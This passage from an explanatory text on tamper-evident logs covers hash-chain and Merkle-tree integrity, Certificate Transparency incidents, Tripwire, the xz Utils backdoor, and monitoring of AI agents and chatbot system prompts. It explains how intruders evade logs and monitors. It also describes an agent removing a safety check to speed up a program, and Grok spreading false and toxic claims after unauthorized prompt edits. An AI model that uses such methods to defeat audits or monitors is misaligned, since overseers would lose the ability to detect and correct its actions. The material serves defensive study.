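The auditor can use k₁ to calculate every later key and check every tag. Suppose an intruder takes control just after the 500th entry. The only key he finds is k₅₀₁. From it he can calculate k₅₀₂ and all later keys, so he can write anything he likes from entry 501 onwards and tag it correctly. But nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so he cannot recover k₅₀₀ or any earlier key. If he changes entry 300, its tag will not match the one the auditor calculates with k₃₀₀.

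Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this kind of protection forward integrity in a 1997 technical report on audit logs. In their model, as Crosby and Wallach summarize it, the machine can be trusted until some moment and may do anything afterwards. Any change to entries from before that moment must be detectable, but changes to later entries need not be.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, in papers published in 1998 and 1999, also used changing keys to keep entries secret. Crosby and Wallach describe a scheme in which the machine generates keys by repeatedly hashing a starting value, and destroys each key after encrypting an entry with it. An intruder therefore cannot find out what the log recorded about him before he took control. A trusted auditor receives the starting value and can decrypt every entry.

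This assumes that the old keys are gone, with no copy left in memory or on a backup. The machine must also tag the entry that records the attack, and change the key, before the attacker gains full control. Zhao and colleagues assume there is just enough time to do this if the machine tags the entry immediately, but not if the entry must first travel to another program. Changing the key less often saves work but weakens the protection. If the machine changes it every hour on the hour, an intruder who breaks in at 02:40 can forge every entry since 02:00.

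The auditor is a weak point too, because the auditor holds k₁ and anyone with k₁ can forge the whole log. The tags therefore prove nothing to a third party who distrusts the auditor. Digital signatures avoid this, because the key that checks a signature cannot make one. Logcrypt, a later design, extended the method to public-key cryptography.

Separate tags do not stop an intruder from cutting off the end of a log. He can delete entries 401 to 500 and leave 400 entries with valid tags, as if the machine had stopped there. Nitro, the logging system that Zhao and colleagues built, prevents this by keeping a single running tag T:

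Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ MAC(kᵢ, xᵢ)

MAC(kᵢ, xᵢ) is the tag for entry i, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit so that combining the same value twice cancels it out. To pass off the first 400 entries as the whole log, the intruder needs T₄₀₀, the combined tag for those entries, but the machine has overwritten it and he finds only T₅₀₀. He can't recover T₄₀₀ from T₅₀₀ because he would have to cancel out the tags of entries 401 to 500, and the machine has destroyed the keys needed to calculate them.

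An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted beside the log, so an intruder could delete recent entries and put back an old tag that matched the remaining entries. Nitro also saves its running tag from time to time, but encrypts it. After detecting tampering, an auditor can use the saved tags to work out how much of the beginning of the log is still genuine.

Tagging takes processor time, and a busy machine may discard entries when its logging program falls behind. Zhao and colleagues measured these losses on virtual machines with 36 processor cores, running each of seven demanding workloads 30 times. QuickLog2, which they considered the best earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31 and 98 percent of its entries, depending on the workload. In a simulation of a mail server, QuickLog2 lost 94 percent and their own system, Nitro, lost 0.4 percent. Nitro's highest loss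 on any workload was 2.2 percent.

QuickLog2 adds cryptography to Linux's standard logging program, which discards entries under heavy load. Nitro's designers wrote the logging and the cryptography together. They shortened the entries to an average of 24 bytes in the mail-server test, compared with 850 for the standard program, and gave each core its own key and running tag so that the cores could work in parallel. They reported that, in their own tests, Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems on demanding workloads and two to ten times better on more ordinary ones such as web browsing.

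Losses as large as QuickLog2's affect a log's security as well as its completeness. If a machine discards an entry before tagging it, the rest of the log still passes every check. If it discards the entry after tagging it, the check fails, but the auditor cannot tell whether the entry was lost to overload or deleted deliberately.

### Merkle trees

Changing the key over time protects old entries from an intruder, but not from an operator who is dishonest from the start and keeps a copy of the first key, k₁. A hash chain constrains such an operator if outsiders hold its hashes, but checking it is laborious. To prove that one entry belongs to the chain, the operator has to supply data for every later entry up to the hash that the outsider holds. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this proof much shorter.

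Take a log of eight entries. Write M(3) for the hash of entry 3, and M(3,4) for the hash that covers entries 3 and 4. The tree combines hashes in pairs until only one is left:

- Entries: M(1), M(2), M(3), M(4), M(5), M(6), M(7), M(8)
- Pairs: M(1,2), M(3,4), M(5,6), M(7,8)
- Fours: M(1,4), M(5,8)
- Root: M(1,8)

Each hash above the bottom row covers the two below it, so M(1,4) = H(M(1,2) ‖ M(3,4)). The root depends on all eight entries. An auditor who has only the root can check that entry 3 is in the log if the operator supplies the entry and three hashes, M(4), M(1,2) and M(5,8). The auditor calculates:

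1. M(3) = H(entry 3)
2. M(3,4) = H(M(3) ‖ M(4))
3. M(1,4) = H(M(1,2) ‖ M(3,4))
4. M(1,8) = H(M(1,4) ‖ M(5,8))

If the result matches the root, entry 3 is in the log in third position. To pass off a different entry, the operator would have to find other data with the same hash.

The auditor also needs to know that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose she saved the root M(1,4) when the log had four entries and now receives the root for eight. The operator also sends her the hash M(5,8), and she uses her saved root to check that H(M(1,4) ‖ M(5,8)) equals the new root. If the operator had changed entry 2 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different M(1,4) and the check would fail. This proof needs only one hash because the old log fills exactly half of the new tree. Other sizes need more, but Crosby and Wallach showed that two hashes per level of the tree are enough.

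Doubling the number of entries in a log adds only one hash to the proof that it contains a particular entry. A hash tree with 30 levels above its entries holds 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, and a proof takes 30 hashes, which is 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. If the same log were a hash chain, the operator would have to send about half a billion hashes on average, or 17 gigabytes.

Crosby and Wallach built such a log and tested it on four million system messages from thirteen of their department's servers. They replayed the messages twenty times to make a log of 80 million entries. A proof for a randomly chosen entry took about 3,100 bytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The proof was longer than its hashes alone because each hash came with 20 bytes of search data and the proof also covered the path to the newest entry.

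On one core of an ordinary 2.4 GHz processor, the program added 1,750 entries a second, while the servers had produced about ten a second. It spent 83 percent of its time signing a new root for each entry, and would have reached 10,500 entries a second with another machine doing the signing. The tree nearly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 gigabytes to a 14-gigabyte log. The program could produce 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries that were still in memory, but only 32 a second for entries anywhere in the log, because it had to wait for the disk.

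These proofs let an auditor check a log without trusting the operator, but only if the outsiders share what they receive. An operator could keep two trees and show the insurer one in which the cleaning program deleted 45 files on Tuesday, and the staff one in which it deleted 3,300. Each tree would pass every check by itself. In Crosby and Wallach's design, therefore, every program that sends an entry receives a signed root in return and passes it on to auditors at once. The auditors exchange roots and demand proofs that each later one extends the earlier ones. At least one auditor has to be honest, and every root has to reach an honest auditor who uses it. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses this kind of tree, as Nordberg (2014) noted in *Auditable logs?*

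A tree can also help people who have time to read only a few entries. If programs mark important entries when they send them, each hash in the tree can include a flag showing whether any entry below it is marked. The operator can then hand over the marked entries with a proof that none is missing. The operator can also delete old entries and prove that he kept every marked one, which is useful where a privacy rule requires deletion. In a test on the four-million-entry log, Crosby and Wallach kept the entries from one server and deleted the other 98 percent, which shrank the tree to about 2 percent of its size. The proofs depend on correct marking, though, and a program that deletes the wrong files by mistake is unlikely to mark those entries as important.

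### False, missing and unread entries

Hashes and tags protect an entry only after the machine calculates them, and they cannot show that the entry was true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for logging AI agents, cannot guarantee that new entries are true once an intruder fully controls the machine. The paper traces this limit back to Schneier and Kelsey.

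These methods also cannot prove that every action has an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals, because their recorder can protect only the events that reach it. Du and Chen's *Audita* (2026) is a system for assigning responsibility among AI agents and robots. They have to assume that the agents influence one another only through the channel that the system records. An auditor who relies on the record cannot see an instruction sent another way. Nitro records 68 kinds of request that programs make to the operating system, and requests of any other kind leave no entry. A program that sends an event to a Merkle tree log can obtain proof that the event went in, but nobody can obtain such proof for an event that no program reported.

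A tamper-evident log exposes tampering only if someone runs the checks. Crosby and Wallach insisted that auditing is part of any such log, because an operator who knows that nobody will check a particular root can falsify the entries behind it without being caught. Checking roots at random catches operators who falsify entries often but, like reading a random sample of entries, will probably miss a single falsification.

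A computer can do this checking quickly because the result does not depend on what the entries mean. Crosby and Wallach's test machine could verify 9,000 proofs a second once it had read them in.

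## Certificate Transparency, a public log that machines read

Checking hashes can show that nobody has altered a log, but finding a harmful entry requires reading the entries. Computers can do this too if the question is simple enough. Certificate Transparency is a system of public, append-only logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can download the logs, and programs search them for certificates that should not exist.

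### What a false certificate makes possible

A web certificate is a file that links a website's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, usually a company, checks that the applicant controls the name, then signs the certificate. When a browser connects to the site, the server presents the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser accepts the certificate if the signature comes from an authority on its stored list of trusted authorities, called a root store.

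Any authority on that list can sign a certificate for almost any name, so one careless or compromised authority endangers every website. Suppose a thief obtains a certificate for a bank's name and the matching private key, and can redirect the bank's traffic. He can then run a copy of the bank's website, and customers' browsers will show it as genuine.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

Browsers worldwide accepted certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. In 2011 an intruder broke into its network and issued himself hundreds of certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the results of an investigation by the security company Fox-IT.

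The intruder entered through DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July and issued his first false certificate on 10 July. A daily automated test was supposed to compare new certificates with the company's office records, but it had stopped working. When it was running again on 19 July, it found certificates that had no matching record. Staff revoked the ones they could find, and by the end of the month they believed they had contained the incident. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticized the company for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

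DigiNotar's staff had missed a certificate that covered every Google service. From 4 August someone used it on a large scale to intercept traffic between Google and people in Iran. On 28 August a Gmail user asked on a Google support forum about a warning from Chrome, which made an extra check on Google's own certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day and was bankrupt three weeks later. Browsers had been checking with one of its servers that the certificate was still valid, and the log of those requests contained 298,140 internet addresses, about 95 percent of them in Iran.

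The certificate servers kept logs too, but only on their own disks, and the intruder had taken over all eight servers. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates from the logs but could find only 333 of the certificates themselves. The other 198 were known only from log entries, which gave each certificate's name but not the serial number needed to revoke it. The servers' databases also contained 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Fox-IT concluded that nobody could verify the total.

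The certificate software signed blocks of its logs, and two log files failed the signature check. The others passed but could still have been incomplete. On the server that issued certificates for the Dutch government, logging stopped for eight hours on 2 July. The intruder might also have backed up a server's log and database, issued certificates and then restored the backup. Fox-IT therefore treated suspicious entries as inconclusive evidence, and did not take their absence to mean that nothing had happened.

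The servers could sign certificates only while the authority's private key was active, and staff activated the keys with smartcards. With an offline record of when each card was in use, even a handwritten one, Fox-IT might have been able to rule out false certificates from any key that was inactive at the time, but DigiNotar had no such record. The company did report that one card, for certificates used in shop payments, had been in a vault throughout the break-in, and Fox-IT excluded only that card's keys from its warning.

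Since nobody could list all the false certificates, Fox-IT advised DigiNotar to rely on a list of the genuine ones. From 1 September, DigiNotar's server reported any certificate missing from the office records to browsers as revoked. Until then it had followed the standard practice of reporting unknown certificates as valid.

### How the public logs work

The break-in helped to motivate Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). A technical specification called RFC 6962 described the first version in 2013. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, published a revised version that formally replaced it, although Chrome's rules still referred to RFC 6962 logs in 2025. The usual procedure has five steps:

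1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp. This is the log operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay.
3. The authority includes the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The operator adds the entry to a Merkle tree and publishes a new signed root.
5. A browser that connects to the website checks the timestamps and refuses the certificate if it has too few. Many browsers require timestamps from at least two logs.

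The last step gives everyone a reason to use the logs. Most actions take effect even if they are not logged, but these browsers reject a certificate without timestamps. An intruder who wants to deceive the browsers' users must therefore submit a false certificate to the logs, where its victim can find it.

The log operator stores the entries but does not judge them. Monitors, which are programs run by website owners or companies working for them, read every new entry and look for particular names. Auditors check the operator's conduct by verifying that the promised certificates are in the tree and that each new root extends the old one. They do not check whether a certificate is false. A browser or a monitor can also act as an auditor.

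Under RFC 9162, an operator may publish a root that is as old as the maximum merge delay, so a false certificate can be in use for up to twice that time before anyone can find it in the log, or two days with the common limit of 24 hours. DigiNotar's intruder issued his first Google certificate on 10 July, and large-scale interception began on 4 August. If the logs had existed and included the certificate, a monitor working for Google could have found it about three weeks before the interception began.

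### Different histories for different readers

A dishonest log operator could still help an impostor by keeping two trees, showing the one containing the false certificate to the victims' browsers and the other to the website owner's monitor. Laurie and colleagues acknowledged that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The log's readers could expose the fraud by comparing the roots they receive, a technique called gossip, but RFC 9162 does not specify how to do it.

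Requiring timestamps from several logs makes the attack harder, because the certificate authority would need help from more than one log operator. A browser could also ask the log to prove that a certificate is in the tree, but the request would reveal to the operator which website the user is visiting.

Chrome used to require one timestamp from a log run by Google. Google now audits some of the timestamps that Chrome users encounter instead, which allows checks on certificates that people have seen in public, according to Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy*. Google also runs a program that checks whether logs are available, include the certificates they should and have consistent trees. Engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours, according to Acer's *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (2025).

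These checks are much better at detecting a large attack than a small one. Browsers asked DigiNotar's server about the false Google certificate roughly 650,000 times. If each request had been a connection, and browsers had reported one connection in 10,000 for auditing, Google would have received about 65 reports. At that rate, an attack on one person that involved only 100 connections would have about a 1 percent chance of producing a report. The checks also rely heavily on Google, which makes Chrome. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*, by Wilson, confirmed that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, recognizes the logs on Chrome's list. Mozilla may still disqualify a log itself.

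### Symantec's test certificates

In September 2015, Google's staff found in the logs that Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued an extended validation certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Authorities check the applicant's identity more thoroughly for this type of certificate, and Chrome already required timestamps for it. Symantec said its employees had made the Thawte certificate during an internal test.

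Symantec's first review found 23 test certificates it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google searched the public logs for a few minutes and found more. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google then required Symantec to log all certificates it issued from June 2016.

Investigators at DigiNotar had to rely on records that the intruder could have altered, whereas an outsider could use the public logs to show that Symantec's own count was too low. But the logs did not reveal the full number, because in 2015 authorities did not have to log most kinds of certificate.

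### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up website addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first was issued.

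Cloudflare runs both logs and a monitor that warns its customers about wrongly issued certificates. It gave three reasons for missing these certificates. First, its system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Second, it had not filtered its alerts well enough, and it owned too many names for staff to keep up with manual reviews. Third, because there were too many alerts, it had not turned them on for all of its own domains.

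Someone raised the matter on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare then received two reports through its programme for reporting security flaws, but staff misjudged both. On 3 September the security team saw a third report on a public mailing list and replied within 34 minutes. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked all of them by the next morning.

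Fina said that the certificates were for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address. It had revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour of issuing them, but the other seven stayed valid for nine to 102 days. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate its service, but it could not rule this out because it probably would not have seen an attacker positioned between a user and Cloudflare.

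Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Most programs that look up addresses do not require timestamps, so certificates for 1.1.1.1 would have worked with those programs even if Fina had not logged them. Fina was in Microsoft's root store but not in those of Chrome, Apple, Android or Mozilla. DeBlasio (2026) noted in *Change to Chrome's CT policy* that Chrome enforces its logging rule only for authorities in its own store.

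Chrome now requires those authorities to log every web certificate they issue, whether or not it is meant for a browser, according to DigiCert's *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs*. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, stopped letting customers opt out on 1 June 2026. Anyone can read the logs, including attackers looking for targets, so some customers had opted out to keep the names of internal or unannounced sites private.

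DigiNotar and Cloudflare both had a way to find false certificates, but in both cases the evidence existed before anyone looked at it. DigiNotar's test, which compared certificates with office records, had broken down. Cloudflare could have compared logged certificates with the ones it had ordered, but it had not turned on the alerts it needed.

### Reading billions of certificates

The logs recorded more than 18 billion certificates between 2013 and November 2025, an average of about four million a day, according to MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency*, which describes the company's own database of them. Reading each day's entries at thirty seconds apiece would take about 1,400 people working around the clock.

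Even programs can miss log entries. Bingyu Li and colleagues, in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019), compared what five monitoring services reported for 6,000 websites. They found that none could guarantee a complete list of a website's certificates, and that for some websites even the combined results were probably incomplete. They also considered it impractical for ordinary website owners to process the logs themselves, so an owner who hires a monitor has to trust that it reads every log and recognizes every form of the owner's name.

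The logs are also changing format. An RFC 6962 log has to answer each reader's request individually. The newer static logs publish the tree as ready-made files, which readers can download and store. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that runs several logs, reported in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) that the new format needs fewer resources and makes the data easier to share. MerkleMap disputes the cost comparison.

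Chrome began accepting timestamps from static logs in March 2025 (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). Static logs must have a maximum merge delay of one minute or less. A false certificate can be in use for up to twice the maximum merge delay before it appears in a log, so this limit falls from two days to two minutes. However, a faster log does not help an owner who is not watching it. Cloudflare took eighteen months to notice Fina's certificates, far longer than even a two-day delay.

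At first Chrome still required at least one timestamp from an RFC 6962 log. In November 2025 it proposed dropping this rule, and authorities could rely on the change from mid-March 2026 at the earliest (DeBlasio 2025, *Discussion*). Three operators had approved static logs by then. According to its page *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, Let's Encrypt runs only static logs in 2026. A monitor that cannot read the new format will miss any certificate that appears only in static logs.

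Operators do not keep their logs online forever. When Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*, announced that the company would switch off some logs from 2024 and 2025, another developer asked him to copy those not yet in a public archive. According to Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), signatures that can withstand quantum computers are larger than current ones and would slow connections that carry logging timestamps, so the body that sets internet standards has formed a working group on the problem.

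### How far the method carries over

A monitor can read four million entries a day because its question is simple. Write D for the names an owner controls and A for the certificates the owner has ordered. For each logged certificate x, the monitor raises an alarm if:

x contains a name in D, and x is not in A

A computer can test this without knowing what the certificate is for or who wants it, because the owner knows both lists beforehand and every certificate states its names in a standard form. Even so, Cloudflare's system failed partly because it did not treat IP addresses as names.

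The same method would work for the overnight cleaning program. Each project team could run a monitor to check whether anyone had deleted its files without its approval. The company could also copy the browser's rule and have its file server refuse any deletion without a signed timestamp from a separate log, so that the log would contain every deletion the server carried out. But unless the server also waited for a monitor's approval, the program would still finish in eleven minutes, and each team would learn which files it had lost only after they were deleted.

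The method works much less well for a system that chooses its own steps. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to find out why a program is slow and fix it. The agent may need to read any of the company's files and change many of them, and nobody can list the correct changes beforehand, because working them out is the agent's job. If A were empty, the monitor would raise an alarm at every change, and staff would soon have more alerts than they could review, as happened at Cloudflare. If A contained every possible change to the program's files, the monitor would raise no alarm when the agent made the program faster by removing a safety check.

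The company can still write rules for some actions the task never requires, such as creating an administrator account or sending customer records outside the company. A monitor can enforce these rules reliably but cannot detect harm that nobody anticipated. This is one reason operators now also use AI models to read agents' logs.

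## File manifests and stored instructions

A person or AI model can learn little from a log without knowing which software carried out the recorded actions. Suppose a log records that a program called "login" ran at 03:00 and admitted a user. The entry would look the same if an intruder had replaced that program with a copy that also accepts a secret password. An investigator can discover the replacement only by comparing the file with a manifest made before the break-in.

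AI systems have the same problem with stored instructions. A chatbot may answer the same question differently from one day to the next because its operator changed one sentence of those instructions, and a log of questions and answers would not show the edit.

### Tripwire

Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University wrote Tripwire in 1992, when administrators were struggling to find all the backdoors, or hidden ways back in, that intruders had left on their machines. *Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) illustrates the problem with an invented administrator, Ellen, who runs 50 computers. One morning she finds that someone logged in at three o'clock with a system manager's powers. The intruder deleted the audit files on each machine before leaving, so Ellen has to work out without a log which of tens of thousands of files he changed.

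With Tripwire she would have prepared for this as follows, according to Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*:

1. She installs a clean copy of the operating system on a machine that is disconnected from any network.
2. She lists the files and directories to watch, and the changes to ignore in each. A log file may grow, for example, but a system program should stay exactly as it is.
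3. Tripwire calculates hashes of every listed file and stores them with the file's size, owner, permissions and dates. This manifest is the baseline.
4. She moves the baseline, the list and Tripwire itself to a disk that the machine cannot write to.
5. Every night, Tripwire scans the files again, compares the results with the baseline and reports any file that someone has added, deleted or changed, apart from the changes she chose to ignore.
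6. She investigates each report. If a change is legitimate, she adds it to a new baseline and protects that in the same way.

The baseline of file hashes needs protection because an intruder who can edit it can replace the hash of the real login program with the hash of his own version. Kim and Spafford considered a paper printout, which no remote intruder can reach, but a nightly program could not easily use it. They preferred a write-protected disk or a closely guarded server. The Tripwire program needs the same protection, because an intruder could replace it with a version that never reports anything.

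Earlier checklists relied on file sizes, dates and short checksums. An intruder with administrator access can reset a date and easily make an altered file match a short checksum. For the login program on a Sun workstation, an ordinary computer of the time could find a file of the same length with the same 16-bit checksum in 0.42 seconds. Matching a 32-bit checksum took four hours. Tripwire therefore used two 128-bit hash functions by default, MD5 and Snefru.

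By February 1994, Kim and Spafford knew of at least seven cases in which Tripwire had alerted administrators to an intruder's tampering. Far more often, administrators found hundreds of changed programs and then learned that another administrator had changed them without telling anyone. Comparing files across machines that should be identical can also reveal a missed update, like the one on a single server at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

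Reviewing legitimate changes is the main burden. Kim and Spafford thought that 300 lines of output a day from each machine would be too much for even the most dedicated administrator. Ellen's 50 machines would produce 15,000 lines, which would take about 21 hours to read at five seconds a line. She can shorten the report by ignoring more kinds of change, but that also gives an intruder more places to hide. For several months, Kim and Spafford resisted letting users update single entries in the baseline, because they feared that easy updates would make people careless about storing it. After they added the feature, users praised it more than almost any other. They still advised against automating too much of the update process. An administrator who approves a list of changes without reading it may add an intruder's file to the new baseline.

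With a nightly scan, a change can also go undetected for up to a day. Two large sites tried to shorten this delay by running Tripwire every hour with every hash function switched on, but each scan was still running when the next one started.

The baseline is useful only if the machine was clean when Tripwire made it. Reinstalling the system was inconvenient, so administrators usually picked a machine they believed nobody had attacked. At one site, that machine turned out to be the first one the intruder had entered. Kim and Spafford wanted software suppliers to publish hashes with their products, which would give customers a reliable list to start from as long as the supplier's own files were clean.

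### The backdoor in xz Utils

xz Utils is a free compression program, and many Linux systems depend on it. In 2024 two of its official releases, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, contained a backdoor. The person who put it there used the name Jia Tan and had spent about three years gaining the trust of the program's maintainer, according to Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*.

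The project kept its source code in a public Git repository, which records every change and links the changes in a hash chain. But Linux distributors often build a program from a release archive, a packed copy that a developer uploads separately. The archive usually contains extra files that make building easier. Jia Tan used this difference between the repository and the archive to split the backdoor into two parts.

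The attacker hid most of the harmful code in the repository, in files that looked like samples for testing the program. Damaged and compressed samples are normal in a compression project, so unreadable files did not stand out. The other part was a modified build script found only in the release archives. When a distribution built the program from the archive, the script decoded the samples and inserted the harmful code into liblzma, a library that other programs use. The project's maintainer, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirmed in *xz backdoor* that the script had never been in the repository and that the samples were harmless without it.

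The backdoor's target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH does not use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to work with another component that does. On those systems, the backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH calls to check a user's key, so an attacker with a particular key could run any command.

The build script also checked its environment and inserted the code only when it was building a Debian or RPM package, the two main formats distributions use, on one common type of Linux machine. Developers who compiled the program themselves would have got a library without the code.

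The archives had valid digital signatures, because Jia Tan was entitled to sign them. Björn Persson noted on a Fedora mailing list that the distribution had stored Jia Tan's public key on 4 May 2023, nearly eleven months before anyone discovered the backdoor. Persson could not tell whether the attacker had been preparing for a long time or had stolen an honest developer's key. A signature shows that whoever holds the key approved those exact files, but not that the files match the repository or that the signer is honest.

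### Half a second

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed over several weeks that logins on computers running Debian's development version used a lot of processor time. He also saw errors from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory faults. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) compares two failed logins, one that took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and one that took 0.807 seconds with it. The backdoor was slow because it searched tables of function names in memory while OpenSSH was starting.

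Freund published his findings on 29 March 2024. Few distributions had adopted the new versions by then, and most of those used them only in pre-release editions. Jia Tan had already tried to remove the Valgrind errors with version 5.6.1. If he had also made the search faster, Freund might have had no reason to investigate.

Tripwire would have been little help on an affected machine. It would have reported that liblzma had changed after the update, but the administrator would have approved the change because the new library came from the distribution's official package. The library would also have matched the hashes published by the supplier.

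### Comparing the archive with the source

A comparison of the release archive's manifest with the repository's would have listed the modified build script as a difference. But release archives often differ from repositories for good reasons, because developers add manual pages and ready-made build scripts. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (Josefsson, 2025) described checking such differences across a whole distribution as hard and boring work. A preliminary analysis in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) found that only 10 of about 61 important Debian packages came directly from the automatic copy of the repository. A reviewer comparing the other packages would have had many harmless files to read.

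Debian also regenerated some build files from their sources instead of trusting the ready-made ones. This did not help, because the modified script was one of the sources. In *New supply-chain security tool*, a message to a mailing list on reproducible builds, Adrian attached the script and challenged readers to find the malicious part without help. His point was that reviewers might have missed it even if it had been in the public repository.

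Rebuilding the program avoids some of this reading. A build is reproducible if two people who compile the same source in the same conditions get bit-for-bit identical files. Anyone can then check that a published program came from the published source. But if both people start from the compromised archive, their files will match and both will contain the backdoor.

Malka, a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, therefore proposed building xz twice, once from the release archive and once from GitHub's automatic copy of the repository, and comparing the results. The archive's build scripts and manual pages can differ from the repository's without affecting the finished library, so a reviewer no longer has to read them. He tested the idea on a clean version, and the two copies of liblzma were identical.

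He then tried it on the backdoored version, and the copies were identical again. NixOS does not build Debian or RPM packages, so the script had not changed the library. The copies differed only when Malka set a variable that made the build look like an RPM build. The one from the archive was then 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained an extra function from the backdoor. His method would have caught the backdoor on the systems it was designed to attack, but not on NixOS.

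The method also requires the program to be reproducible. xz was reproducible in all 17 versions of NixOS that Malka sampled from 2017 to 2023, but one or two other basic packages were not reproducible in 12 of them. NixOS also uses xz to build other software, so a compromised copy could in theory tamper with the second build to make the results match. Malka thought such an attack would be extremely complex.

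Signed build records address the gap between archive and repository more directly. In the in-toto framework, each step in building a program produces a signed list of its input and output files, with their hashes. SLSA sets requirements for such records. A distribution could have refused any xz archive without a record showing that an automated service had built it from a particular version of the repository. Jia Tan would then have had to put the build script in the repository, where more people might have seen it. This leaves open Adrian's question of whether any of them would have recognized it.

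A newer approach tests what the program does instead of what it contains. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that feeds a new version of a program many automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system. Lily reports an input if it leads to a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce. In tests on 50 backdoored and 50 safe releases, Lily detected 83 percent of the backdoors on average and raised false alarms on 4.3 percent of the safe releases.

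At that rate, a distribution that checked 10,000 harmless releases would get about 430 false alarms. Each alarm points to fewer than a dozen lines of code, so it is much easier to review than a full list of changed files. Kokkonis and colleagues estimated that Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks, but xz was not one of them.

### Grok's changed instructions

Most AI chatbots work from a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the operator places before each conversation. An operator can change a chatbot's behaviour in millions of conversations by editing the prompt, without changing the model. The prompt therefore belongs in the manifest, as a program's settings file does.

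Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, answers users on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its prompt without authorization. Grok then repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The new instruction applied even to unrelated questions, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

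xAI published a statement two days later, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced. It said that the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company gave the time of the edit but not the time when it removed it, so nobody can work out from the statement how long the altered prompt was live. xAI had a review process for such changes, but someone had circumvented it, and the company did not say who, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted.

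It was the second such incident in about three months. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Donald Trump and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). After the May incident, xAI promised stricter checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

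Grok also questioned the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. At first it was unclear whether this had the same cause (The Decoder, 2025), but xAI later attributed it to the unauthorized edit. Outsiders had to rely on the company's account. If the log had included a hash of the prompt in force for each answer, an auditor with access to the log could have tested that explanation by comparing the answers Grok gave under each prompt.

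In July, after further changes, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and producing other toxic content. xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions on Tuesday, 8 July, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said the changes appeared to have encouraged the toxic answers and warned that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. This makes a prompt harder to review than a program's settings, because a reviewer can read every word of it and still misjudge how the model will respond.

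Publishing prompts lets outsiders read the instructions that xAI says it uses and compare each version with the last. Anyone who kept a copy of the repository can also detect later attempts to rewrite its history. But readers cannot verify that the running chatbot uses the published text, because someone who secretly edits the live prompt has no reason to update the copy on GitHub. Jia Tan similarly kept his build script out of the xz repository, so people who inspected the repository could not see everything that went into the software.

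Publication is therefore most useful for changes that the company makes openly. Critics can object to a badly worded instruction within hours, if they notice it. To catch an unauthorized edit, xAI would have to compare the live prompt with the approved one automatically, much as Tripwire compares files with a baseline. A system prompt is a single short file that should change only after review, so this comparison could run every minute and would produce few false alarms.

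### What an agent's manifest must hold

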